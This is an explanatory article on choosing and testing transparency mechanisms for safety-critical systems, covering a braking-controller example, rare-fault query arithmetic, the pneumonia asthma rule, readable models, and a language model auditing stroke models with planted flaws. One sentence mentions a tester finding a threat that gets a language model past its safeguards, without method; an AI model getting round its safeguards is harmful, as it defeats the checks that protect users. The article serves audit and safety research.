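# How to choose and test transparency mechanisms for safety-critical automated systems

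## What a system can expose, to whom, and how the exposure can be tested

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, destroy property or badly damage the environment. Pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and the control rooms of nuclear plants are standard examples. Such a system is automated to the extent that software makes decisions a person would otherwise make. The software may act on its decisions directly, as an autopilot does, or offer them as advice, as a program that reads medical scans does. Much of this software now contains machine-learning models, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing the rules themselves. The result can be millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the system will do next.

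People who must rely on an automated system, approve it, or find out why it failed need to know how it behaves or why. A transparency mechanism is any arrangement that lets one of them learn this, such as a readable model, an explanation shown beside an output, a log, a document, or a right of access. These mechanisms differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal, and a mechanism that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

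Suppose a car has an automatic braking controller. A camera and a radar feed a neural network, which is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths, called weights, come from training. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. A few lines of ordinary code apply the brakes when the score exceeds 0.8 and a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. The controller's operating domain, the conditions its designers intended it for and an authority approved, is all daylight driving below 80 km/h. When the sun is low behind a pedestrian, the score sometimes drops to nearly zero, and nobody has noticed this fault.

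### Internals, behaviour and records

Internal access, or white-box access, is the ability to examine a system's code, weights, intermediate states and activations (the numbers that pass between a neural network's layers as it handles one input). Query access, or black-box access, is the ability only to send inputs and observe outputs. Development records are the documents, data, code history and test results that show how people built the system.

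The value of each mechanism depends on its recipient, the person or body it serves. The braking controller has at least three recipients: the driver, the crash investigator, and the certifier. The certifier decides whether the system meets the safety requirements for use.

| | Driver | Certifier | Crash investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | Next to nothing usable at speed, except perhaps a warning light tied to the score | The braking rule and its 0.8 threshold, plus weights to run, probe and alter | If the car saved them, the last scores and activations: did the network miss the pedestrian, or did the code ignore a good score? |
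| Inputs and outputs | A feel for when the car brakes | Results from thousands of staged or simulated scenes | Whether the same scene, replayed, produces the same failure |
| Development records | A line in the manual about low sun, if anyone wrote one | Which scenes the training data covered and which tests the controller failed | Whether the manufacturer knew about low sun, and what the last update changed |

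A driver gains more from one sentence in the manual than from all of the system's weights. A crash investigator can examine the system's activations only if a recorder saved them, because they are otherwise lost within moments, so someone has to choose to install a recorder before the crash. Because of differences like these, the technical standard IEEE 7001 grades transparency separately for each kind of recipient.

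Car buyers already depend on query access. New-car rating programmes judge automatic braking by whether it works in preset scenarios, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Their own proposal for testing driverless cars also needs no knowledge of the internals, which they count as an advantage because every manufacturer then faces the same test. However, a failed test reveals little about its cause. In an example from the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a tester finds a threat that gets a language model past its safeguards but still does not know which components failed or how to repair them. Similarly, a certifier who watches a car hit a dummy at sunset cannot tell whether the camera saturated, the training data held too few sunsets, or the threshold was too high. For language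 models, it is disputed whether query access is ever enough for a full audit.

People rarely get to choose their level of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts incident investigators by what they can obtain. The company that owns a model typically holds its weights and training data, while a company that deploys someone else's model holds logs and settings. An outside regulator who arrives after the incident typically starts with only observable behaviour and needs the owner's cooperation for anything deeper. The investigator with the strongest public duty to explain a crash may therefore start with the least access. *Position* (2026) uses the term "audit gap" for a related mismatch, between the access that a piece of safety evidence presupposes and the access an independent checker can get.

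### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Internal access helps only as far as someone can understand the internals. A readable model, also called inherently interpretable, is simple enough for a person to inspect directly. The usual example is a short list of if-then rules. If the braking controller consisted of the rule "brake when the radar reports an object closer than 20 metres and closing faster than 5 metres per second", a certifier could check it in a minute and then consider what it leaves out.

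Readability is a matter of degree. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) places models on a spectrum of complexity, along which expert inspection gradually becomes infeasible, and notes that opaque models are worth using on unstructured data such as images, where simpler ones struggle. The braking controller would therefore probably have a readable braking rule that acts on the output of an unreadable pedestrian detector.

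For the unreadable part, engineers can add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour produced by a separate method after training. One common kind marks the region of an image that most influenced the output. Another uses a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original's outputs, to describe the original. Engineers might fit a ten-line rule list to the braking network's decisions in a million scenes and find that the two agree in 99% of them. The low-sun failures could still all be among the 1% of scenes where the two disagree.

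Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation seems to people. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, discusses a photograph that a classifier labels "beagle" and a second algorithm that cuts out the part of the image responsible for the label. Whether the cut-out should include the dog's legs depends on what the classifier uses, not on what people think matters in a picture of a beagle. Weller also cites a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well on its test images. An explanation suggested that it might be relying on snow in the background. The explanation was useful because it gave a reason that looks silly to a person, whereas a method tuned to please its audience would have pointed to the animal.

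### Transparency as a means

Weller argues more broadly that transparency is often a means to another goal, and that people who forget this can fail to achieve it. In the main example, the driverless car, people want reliable safety, and engineers might save more lives by working on safety directly than by trying to understand the software completely. Society may well settle for demanding tests like those used for aircraft autopilots. If a vehicle passes them and accidents are very rare, Weller thinks it may make sense to proceed "even without full transparency".

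Requiring a readable system could make the braking controller less safe. If the manufacturer replaced the network with radar rules to satisfy the certifier, everyone could read every line, but the car would miss pedestrians that the network would have detected.

The argument assumes that someone can establish the accident rate without understanding the system. If tests can establish it, the benefits of transparency have to outweigh its drawbacks, as with any other feature. Otherwise, some view of the internals or the records may be the best evidence available. Weller allows for this, describing transparency as an imperfect proxy for properties that are hard to measure, such as robustness.

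Safety engineers have made similar choices about where transparency belongs. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) bases its assurance case on four core principles (justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for human autonomy) and gives transparency a supporting role. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. Regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often rely on such cases before they approve a system.

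Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, separate the two goals completely. They propose a certificate for neural networks, using an emergency-braking vision system as an example. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to cover. A statistical procedure then uses query access to bound the real failure rate. They state that the certificate does not address explainability and does not hold outside the chosen range of inputs. The certificate remains a proposal, since they give no measured results for the braking system.

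### Three questions for any mechanism

A transparency mechanism needs separate tests for whether what it shows is true of the system, whether it shows enough for the purpose, and whether the recipient acts better because of it. A mechanism can do well on any one of these and fail the other two.

Testing whether a mechanism's output is true is easiest when the tester already knows the answer. In a planted-flaw test, someone puts known faults into a system and sees whether a mechanism or an auditor reveals them. An engineer could train a copy of the braking network to ignore pedestrians who carry red umbrellas, then give the copy and its explanation tool to a colleague who doesn't know about the flaw. If the colleague never suspects umbrellas, the tool has failed. The test's weakness is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

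How much a system needs to expose depends on what the information is for. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) reports a template by Ward and Habli for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a given context, and its first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. For example, a log that stores a car's brake commands once a second may be accurate but too coarse for an investigator who has to reconstruct the last second and a half before a crash.

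Weller suggests testing whether information helps recipients act better by measuring how much their performance at a task improves after they receive it, which is easier than measuring what they have understood. Recent experiments suggest that explanations do not always bring this improvement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which would matter to anyone who has only seconds to act.

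*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. Testing only correct advice would have made the explanations look successful. None of the participants was driving a car, so applying the results to a braking controller is an inference, but tests of such a controller still need to include cases where the system is wrong.

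Explanations can also change behaviour while carrying no information. Weller recounts a 1978 study in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When they said they had to make copies, 93% agreed, about as many as when they gave a genuine reason (94%). A manufacturer that wants drivers to feel comfortable could exploit the same effect.

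### How many queries a rare fault takes

Query access has a limit that simple arithmetic exposes. Suppose the braking fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 operating situations, so that p = 0.0001. One random query misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, that second figure has to fall to 0.05:

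n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 / −0.000100005 ≈ 29,956

The certifier needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of meeting the fault. With 10,000, the chance is only 63%. The number needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the probability that a query triggers the fault, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. A fault ten times rarer therefore takes ten times the queries. Even a 1-in-10,000 fault would appear about 100 times a day on the road if 100,000 cars each met ten such situations daily.

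This holds only if the queries are independent and occur in the same proportions as on real roads, and if the tester recognises a failure on seeing one. Testing thirty thousand scenes at noon, for example, would not show how the system performs in low sun. Stricter targets require far more testing. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion operating hours, which by simple counting would take some three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate. Their procedure tries to avoid this by extrapolating from the network's confidence scores, which it assumes follow a bell curve. But it also averages over many images, and for that it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. Estimating an average to within one in a billion with 99% confidence this way takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, so it is hard to see how anyone could issue the certificate at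 that threshold.

Targeting queries can greatly reduce how many a tester needs. If low sun occurs in 1 of 100 situations and the controller fails in 1 of 100 of those, a tester who queries only low-sun scenes needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester can then multiply the failure rate found there by 1/100 to get low sun's contribution to the failure rate on the road. Importance sampling generalizes this method. Testers sample dangerous cases more often than they occur, then divide each result by the factor by which they oversampled that case.

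Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to make hostile moves at critical moments. On a two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate a vehicle's crash rate to a set precision, while their method needed about 91,000. Crashes happened in roughly 3 of every 1,000 hostile tests, compared with 1.6 in 10 million ordinary ones, and after reweighting, the hostile tests gave a crash rate that matched the ordinary one. A gain that large isn't guaranteed. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over random simulation in a highway scenario.

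Targeting also requires some idea of what is likely to challenge the vehicle. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) use surrogate models in place of a vehicle whose internals are unknown, drawing on results from earlier vehicles to work out which moves will challenge it most. If a tester doesn't suspect that low sun is a problem and the surrogates handle it well, the tests may rarely include it.

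Testers with internal access can direct their search for rare failures. Anyone who reads the handwritten part of the controller could find a line that discards camera detections when the image saturates, without running any queries. The network contains no such line, but a tester can use its weights to calculate which small changes to an image lower the pedestrian score fastest, and follow them towards glare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used calculations of this kind on small language models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs, at which random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero. The guided search performed best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the activations and doesn't need to find a triggering input. Both beat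 random sampling, but such estimates have their own biases. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse, and that a cautious auditor may prefer one that tends to overstate the risk.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from a network's weights how a whole distribution of inputs spreads through its layers, without querying the network. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples would take, they kept the relative error under 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000. So far this works for networks with random weights, before any training, whereas a braking network is trained. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will also require access to the training history,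 which would make development records part of the calculation.

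## The pneumonia risk model: choosing a model that people can read

In the mid-1990s, researchers built pneumonia risk models with a dangerous fault. No number of test queries would have revealed it, because it would have counted as correct on their test data. The researchers noticed the fault because one of the models consisted of rules that people could read.

The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described what had happened and returned to the data with a newer kind of readable model.

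### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

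The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but they noticed it had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

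Ordinary testing would not have caught this error. The usual test applies a model to patients left out of its training data, but the patients with asthma in that group had received the same intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better for doing so.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were worried about the patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home, and nobody could read the network to find out. The researchers therefore judged the neural networks too risky for a trial on real patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had the asthma pattern too, but as a negative weight that they could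 change to zero or a positive number.

### An additive model that clinicians can edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as the opaque ones but still allowed this kind of correction. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Each record had 46 features, including age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

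Their model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline score. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve showing how much each value of one feature adds to or subtracts from the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a reader can view it as a heat map. In a GA2M each fⱼ can bend to fit the data, whereas in logistic regression it has to be a straight line.

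The shape function for age is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. A death rate of 10% corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.2. If an 86-year-old patient also has a temperature above 41.5°C, which adds about 1 point, and every other term is zero, the total is −0.85 and the predicted probability of death is 30%. A reader can redo this sum by hand and see how much each term contributed to the rise from 10% to 30%.

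To train the model, the program first builds the single-feature curves out of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. It then ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the most useful. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, so the model had 56 terms, including the single-feature curves. Developers now call this kind of model an explainable boosting machine, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes its implementation in the free software package InterpretML.

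Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They reported these AUC figures:

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
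| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences in AUC between the pneumonia models are small given the size of the test set. If the test patients died at the same rate as the rest, only about 470 of them died, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.011. The best and worst models differ by 0.014. The comparison is more precise than those standard errors suggest because the models were tested on the same patients, but it is still better evidence that the readable model was no less accurate than the others than that it was more accurate. The comparison also leaves out the neural networks from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues report that those networks beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which makes them roughly as accurate as the GA2M.

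The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph on which the risk score drops for patients with asthma. A clinician can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because the model might learn the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. The old records are little help in choosing the new value because they contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care. The corrected model might even score slightly worse on the original test set.

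The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently treated all rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero.

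The graphs show associations, which readers can easily mistake for causes. For example, predicted risk jumps at age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, or might be a chance pattern in the data. Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the terms that matter most for each patient. That helps a doctor with one patient, but a certifier looking for another asthma rule would still have thousands of graphs to check.

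### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) generalized from this kind of experience, arguing that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

Part of Rudin's argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal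 history, which are correlated with race, in a way that the simple model couldn't represent.

Complicated models are also easier to use wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin sets against it a model with three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
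- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm found them by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, so it included a rule only if the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty.

COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it. Rudin therefore distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret. She sees the commercial value of secrecy as the hardest obstacle to readable models. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

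### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that accuracy and readability don't necessarily conflict, at least for structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results and then fix the data improved performance more than changing the algorithm did.

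Later medical results mostly agree. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024) found that readable models lost only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of AUC on intensive-care data, even when they used just 2.2% of the patient features. In the next case, four types of model fitted to stroke data also performed almost equally well.

Broader comparisons support Rudin's view less. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets, using Elo ratings like those in chess. The explainable boosting machine scored 1292 at its best, against 1569 for the top neural network and 919 for linear models. The 277-point gap means that the network should beat the boosting machine on about 83% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the benchmark also compares errors. On average, the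 best model on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the boosting machine's. An improvement of that size would raise an AUC of 0.857 to about 0.878. Much of the gap came from tuning. With default settings, the boosting machine scored 1202 and LightGBM, a popular opaque model made of boosted trees, scored 1206.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found almost no gap between the explainable boosting machine and LightGBM across 40 datasets. Their average ranks were 2.75 and 2.80, where 1 is the best possible. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080. The paper's own readable models, which are more compact, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points, so the loss in performance depends partly on how compact a model has to be.

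Opaque models have probably widened the gap that TabArena measured in 2025. One of them, TabPFN, is a neural network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions on a new one straight away. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, another strong boosted-tree model. In the leaderboards of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest new version is roughly 250 and 800 Elo points above TabPFN-2.6.

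These benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they can't test Rudin's claim that reading a model helps people improve the data. They do show that readable models can be less accurate, so a developer has to measure the difference for the task at hand and should try several readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best when the target was a number. For classification tasks, such as predicting who will die, the ranking was harder to predict.

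### Testing in place of understanding

Some medical ethicists would use the more accurate model even if it is opaque. They point out that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. These ethicists argue that patients need evidence that a system works for a specific task, and that more patients may die if doctors use a less accurate model because people can read it.

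The same argument supports another reading of the asthma case, in which the models correctly predicted who would die under standard care and the mistake was using them to decide who could go without it. With detailed data on each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have shown that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

That diagnosis seems right, but the researchers noticed that the treatment data were missing because they could read the rule. The comparison with drugs is also flawed, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas the researchers had only shown that the pneumonia networks could predict deaths among patients whom doctors had treated in the usual way. Equivalent evidence would have required a trial in which some patients stayed at home based on a network's predictions, and the researchers rejected the networks because they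 feared what would happen in such a trial. Running a network without acting on its predictions would have been safe, but it would again have recorded only outcomes under the doctors' care.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, make the broader legal case for validation, which means checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They argue that a valid but opaque diagnostic tool can be acceptable, while an explainable system without full validation is unsuitable for high-stakes use. They want tests before and after deployment, independent auditors, and legal liability for failures. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and would still require explainability where its cost is reasonable and its benefits are significant. They leave open how far anyone can establish validity in systems that keep changing. For pneumonia,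 the hard part would be choosing the right test, since a validator who used the hospital's own records would have passed the faulty model.

Other writers take positions in between. Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but doesn't think it applies to all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate, although two of the experiments described earlier found no such gain among general users.

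### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

The researchers who found the asthma rule were experts examining a model before anyone used it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead tested how ordinary people use a readable model to make a series of decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

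The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that predicted apartment prices from two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the other half saw only the predicted price. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. The four model groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

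People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, everyone with a model did better than people without one, but worse than if they had copied the model's answer.

The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

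The likely reason is that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the warning, visible weights again made them worse at correcting the model. Among those who did, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

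The participants were laypeople recruited online, and the study covered only one kind of model in one domain, so doctors using a pneumonia score might behave differently. Still, the result undermines the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its errors while using it. Readability did help people who set out to look for faults, as it had in the pneumonia project. The experimenters designed the misleading apartments by looking at the large weight on bathrooms and working out where it would fail. For people making decisions case by case, a warning about unusual inputs helped more than seeing the weights.

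### The UK regulator's steps for choosing a model

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published advice on when to choose a readable model. ICO's *Task 3* asks an organisation to work through roughly these steps:

1. Find out what the field expects. Lenders usually have to justify individual credit decisions, which favours fully transparent models. Medicine puts more weight on extensive performance testing.
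2. Consider the effect on people. Software that sorts patients in an emergency department needs more care than software that sorts feedback forms.
3. Measure the accuracy and readability of the existing system, to give any replacement a baseline to beat.
4. Look at the data. For social or demographic data, where discrimination is a risk, choose a readable model and avoid black boxes. Physical or biological data used for scientific insight or for operating equipment, such as a vehicle's cameras, may justify a more complex model. In safety-critical uses, give accuracy, security, reliability and robustness heavy weight. If a system uses both kinds of data and directly affects individuals, consider both bias and safety.
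5. Try readable methods first where they suit the task. The ICO's list includes rule lists, decision trees, logistic regression and generalized additive models, with the caution that some of these become harder to read as the number of inputs grows.
6. Use a black box only after examining its risks, confirming that the organisation can manage it responsibly, and finding explanation tools good enough for the field. Keep a record of the reasons.

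These steps suggest using an additive model to predict pneumonia risk, because the data mix age and gender with blood tests, the output affects individual patients, and a readable method was as accurate as the opaque ones. They suggest an opaque model for the braking controller's pedestrian detector, because the ICO accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images are likely to be opaque.

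The guidance also covers "challenger" models, which are opaque models that an organisation trains on the same data as its readable one, for comparison. Banks and insurers already use them this way, while keeping readable models for decisions about customers. A hospital could do the same to measure how much accuracy it loses by using an additive model. If staff see the challenger's results when making decisions about patients, the ICO expects the hospital to document and explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

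## The stroke models: finding planted flaws through queries alone

Comparing predictions with outcomes could not expose the asthma rule. Querying the model twice with the same patient's record, changing only the asthma entry, probably would have exposed it by showing whether the predicted risk fell. A doctor could run this test on a neural network without seeing its weights. But it is hard to know which changes to try, and to tell a serious fault from the small irregularities that any model picks up from real data.

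In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model can do this work. They planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit the models blind, with query access only.

### Eight clean models and 24 flawed ones

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the remaining 7,686 for testing. Each model used 25 facts recorded at enrolment, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some models predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency at six months.

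For each outcome they fitted a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (the additive kind of model from the pneumonia case), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All eight had an AUC between 0.789 and 0.794, so the opaque models gained nothing in accuracy. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a term to its output:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Here f(x) is the original model's log-odds for patient x, and δ is the flaw. Each copy had one of these flaws:

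- **Under-predicted subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. The subgroups held 6% to 13% of the training patients.
- **Reversed risk factor.** δ is −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with one established risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy".
- **Implausible step.** δ is +1 or −1 for everyone above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

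A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. Subtracting 1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%. The same subtraction would lower a 21.5% risk of death, the average among the later patients, to about 9%. The reversals could have a larger effect. In one of the boosted-tree models, drowsiness changed the log-odds by about 0.77 on average, and the flaw subtracted twice that. For a drowsy patient whose risk would be 50% if alert, the flaw therefore lowered the predicted risk from 68% to 32%.

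Astra's only tool was a calculator that ran its code and returned the model's log-odds for any patients it invented. The prompt described the inputs and didn't mention planted flaws, but it listed three kinds of problem to find, the same three that Liu and Yang had planted. Astra also had to write a surrogate model and list any relationships a doctor would not expect, all in a format that a program could check. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, and a typical audit took 16 minutes.

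Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before they trained any model. Astra was credited with finding a subgroup if its Jaccard index with the planted one (the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either) was at least 0.5 and the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. For a reversal, Astra had to name the right factor. For a step, it had to give the right input, the right sign and roughly the right cut-off.

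### Nearly every flaw found, by a script as well

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so the repeats added no information about the success rate. The 72 audits therefore count as 24 independent results, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

Flaws that affected few patients weren't much harder to find, because Astra chose its own inputs. One flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, and all three audits found it even though only 1% of patients were unconscious. A tester who sampled real patients at random would rarely have seen one of them, but an auditor can change "unconscious" from 0 to 1.

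All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression with the effect of a visuospatial disorder reversed. Liu and Yang point out that this was the smallest reversal they planted. It shifted the affected patients by 0.58 on average, but Astra found another reversal with an average shift of 0.63. Size may therefore not be the whole explanation, though one missed model isn't enough to tell.

The surrogates also closely reproduced the audited models' log-odds on the later patients, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. An additive surrogate of the kind an analyst might fit scored 0.959. Astra's surrogates were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. A high R² is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured a particular flaw. A shift of −1 in the log-odds of 7% of patients contributes only about 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065 to the variance, so a surrogate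 could miss it completely and still have a high R².

Astra's score is best judged against that of a program Liu and Yang wrote for the task, which found all 24 flaws, also using only queries. The program searched combinations of up to three conditions for subgroups whose risk differed from what their other inputs implied, checked the direction of each established risk factor's effect, and looked for jumps in the average prediction as one continuous input changed. Liu and Yang knew which flaws to look for and gave the program the list of established factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and devise its own search. Still, a certifier who already knows what kinds of flaw to look for should write such a program first, because it costs almost nothing to run.

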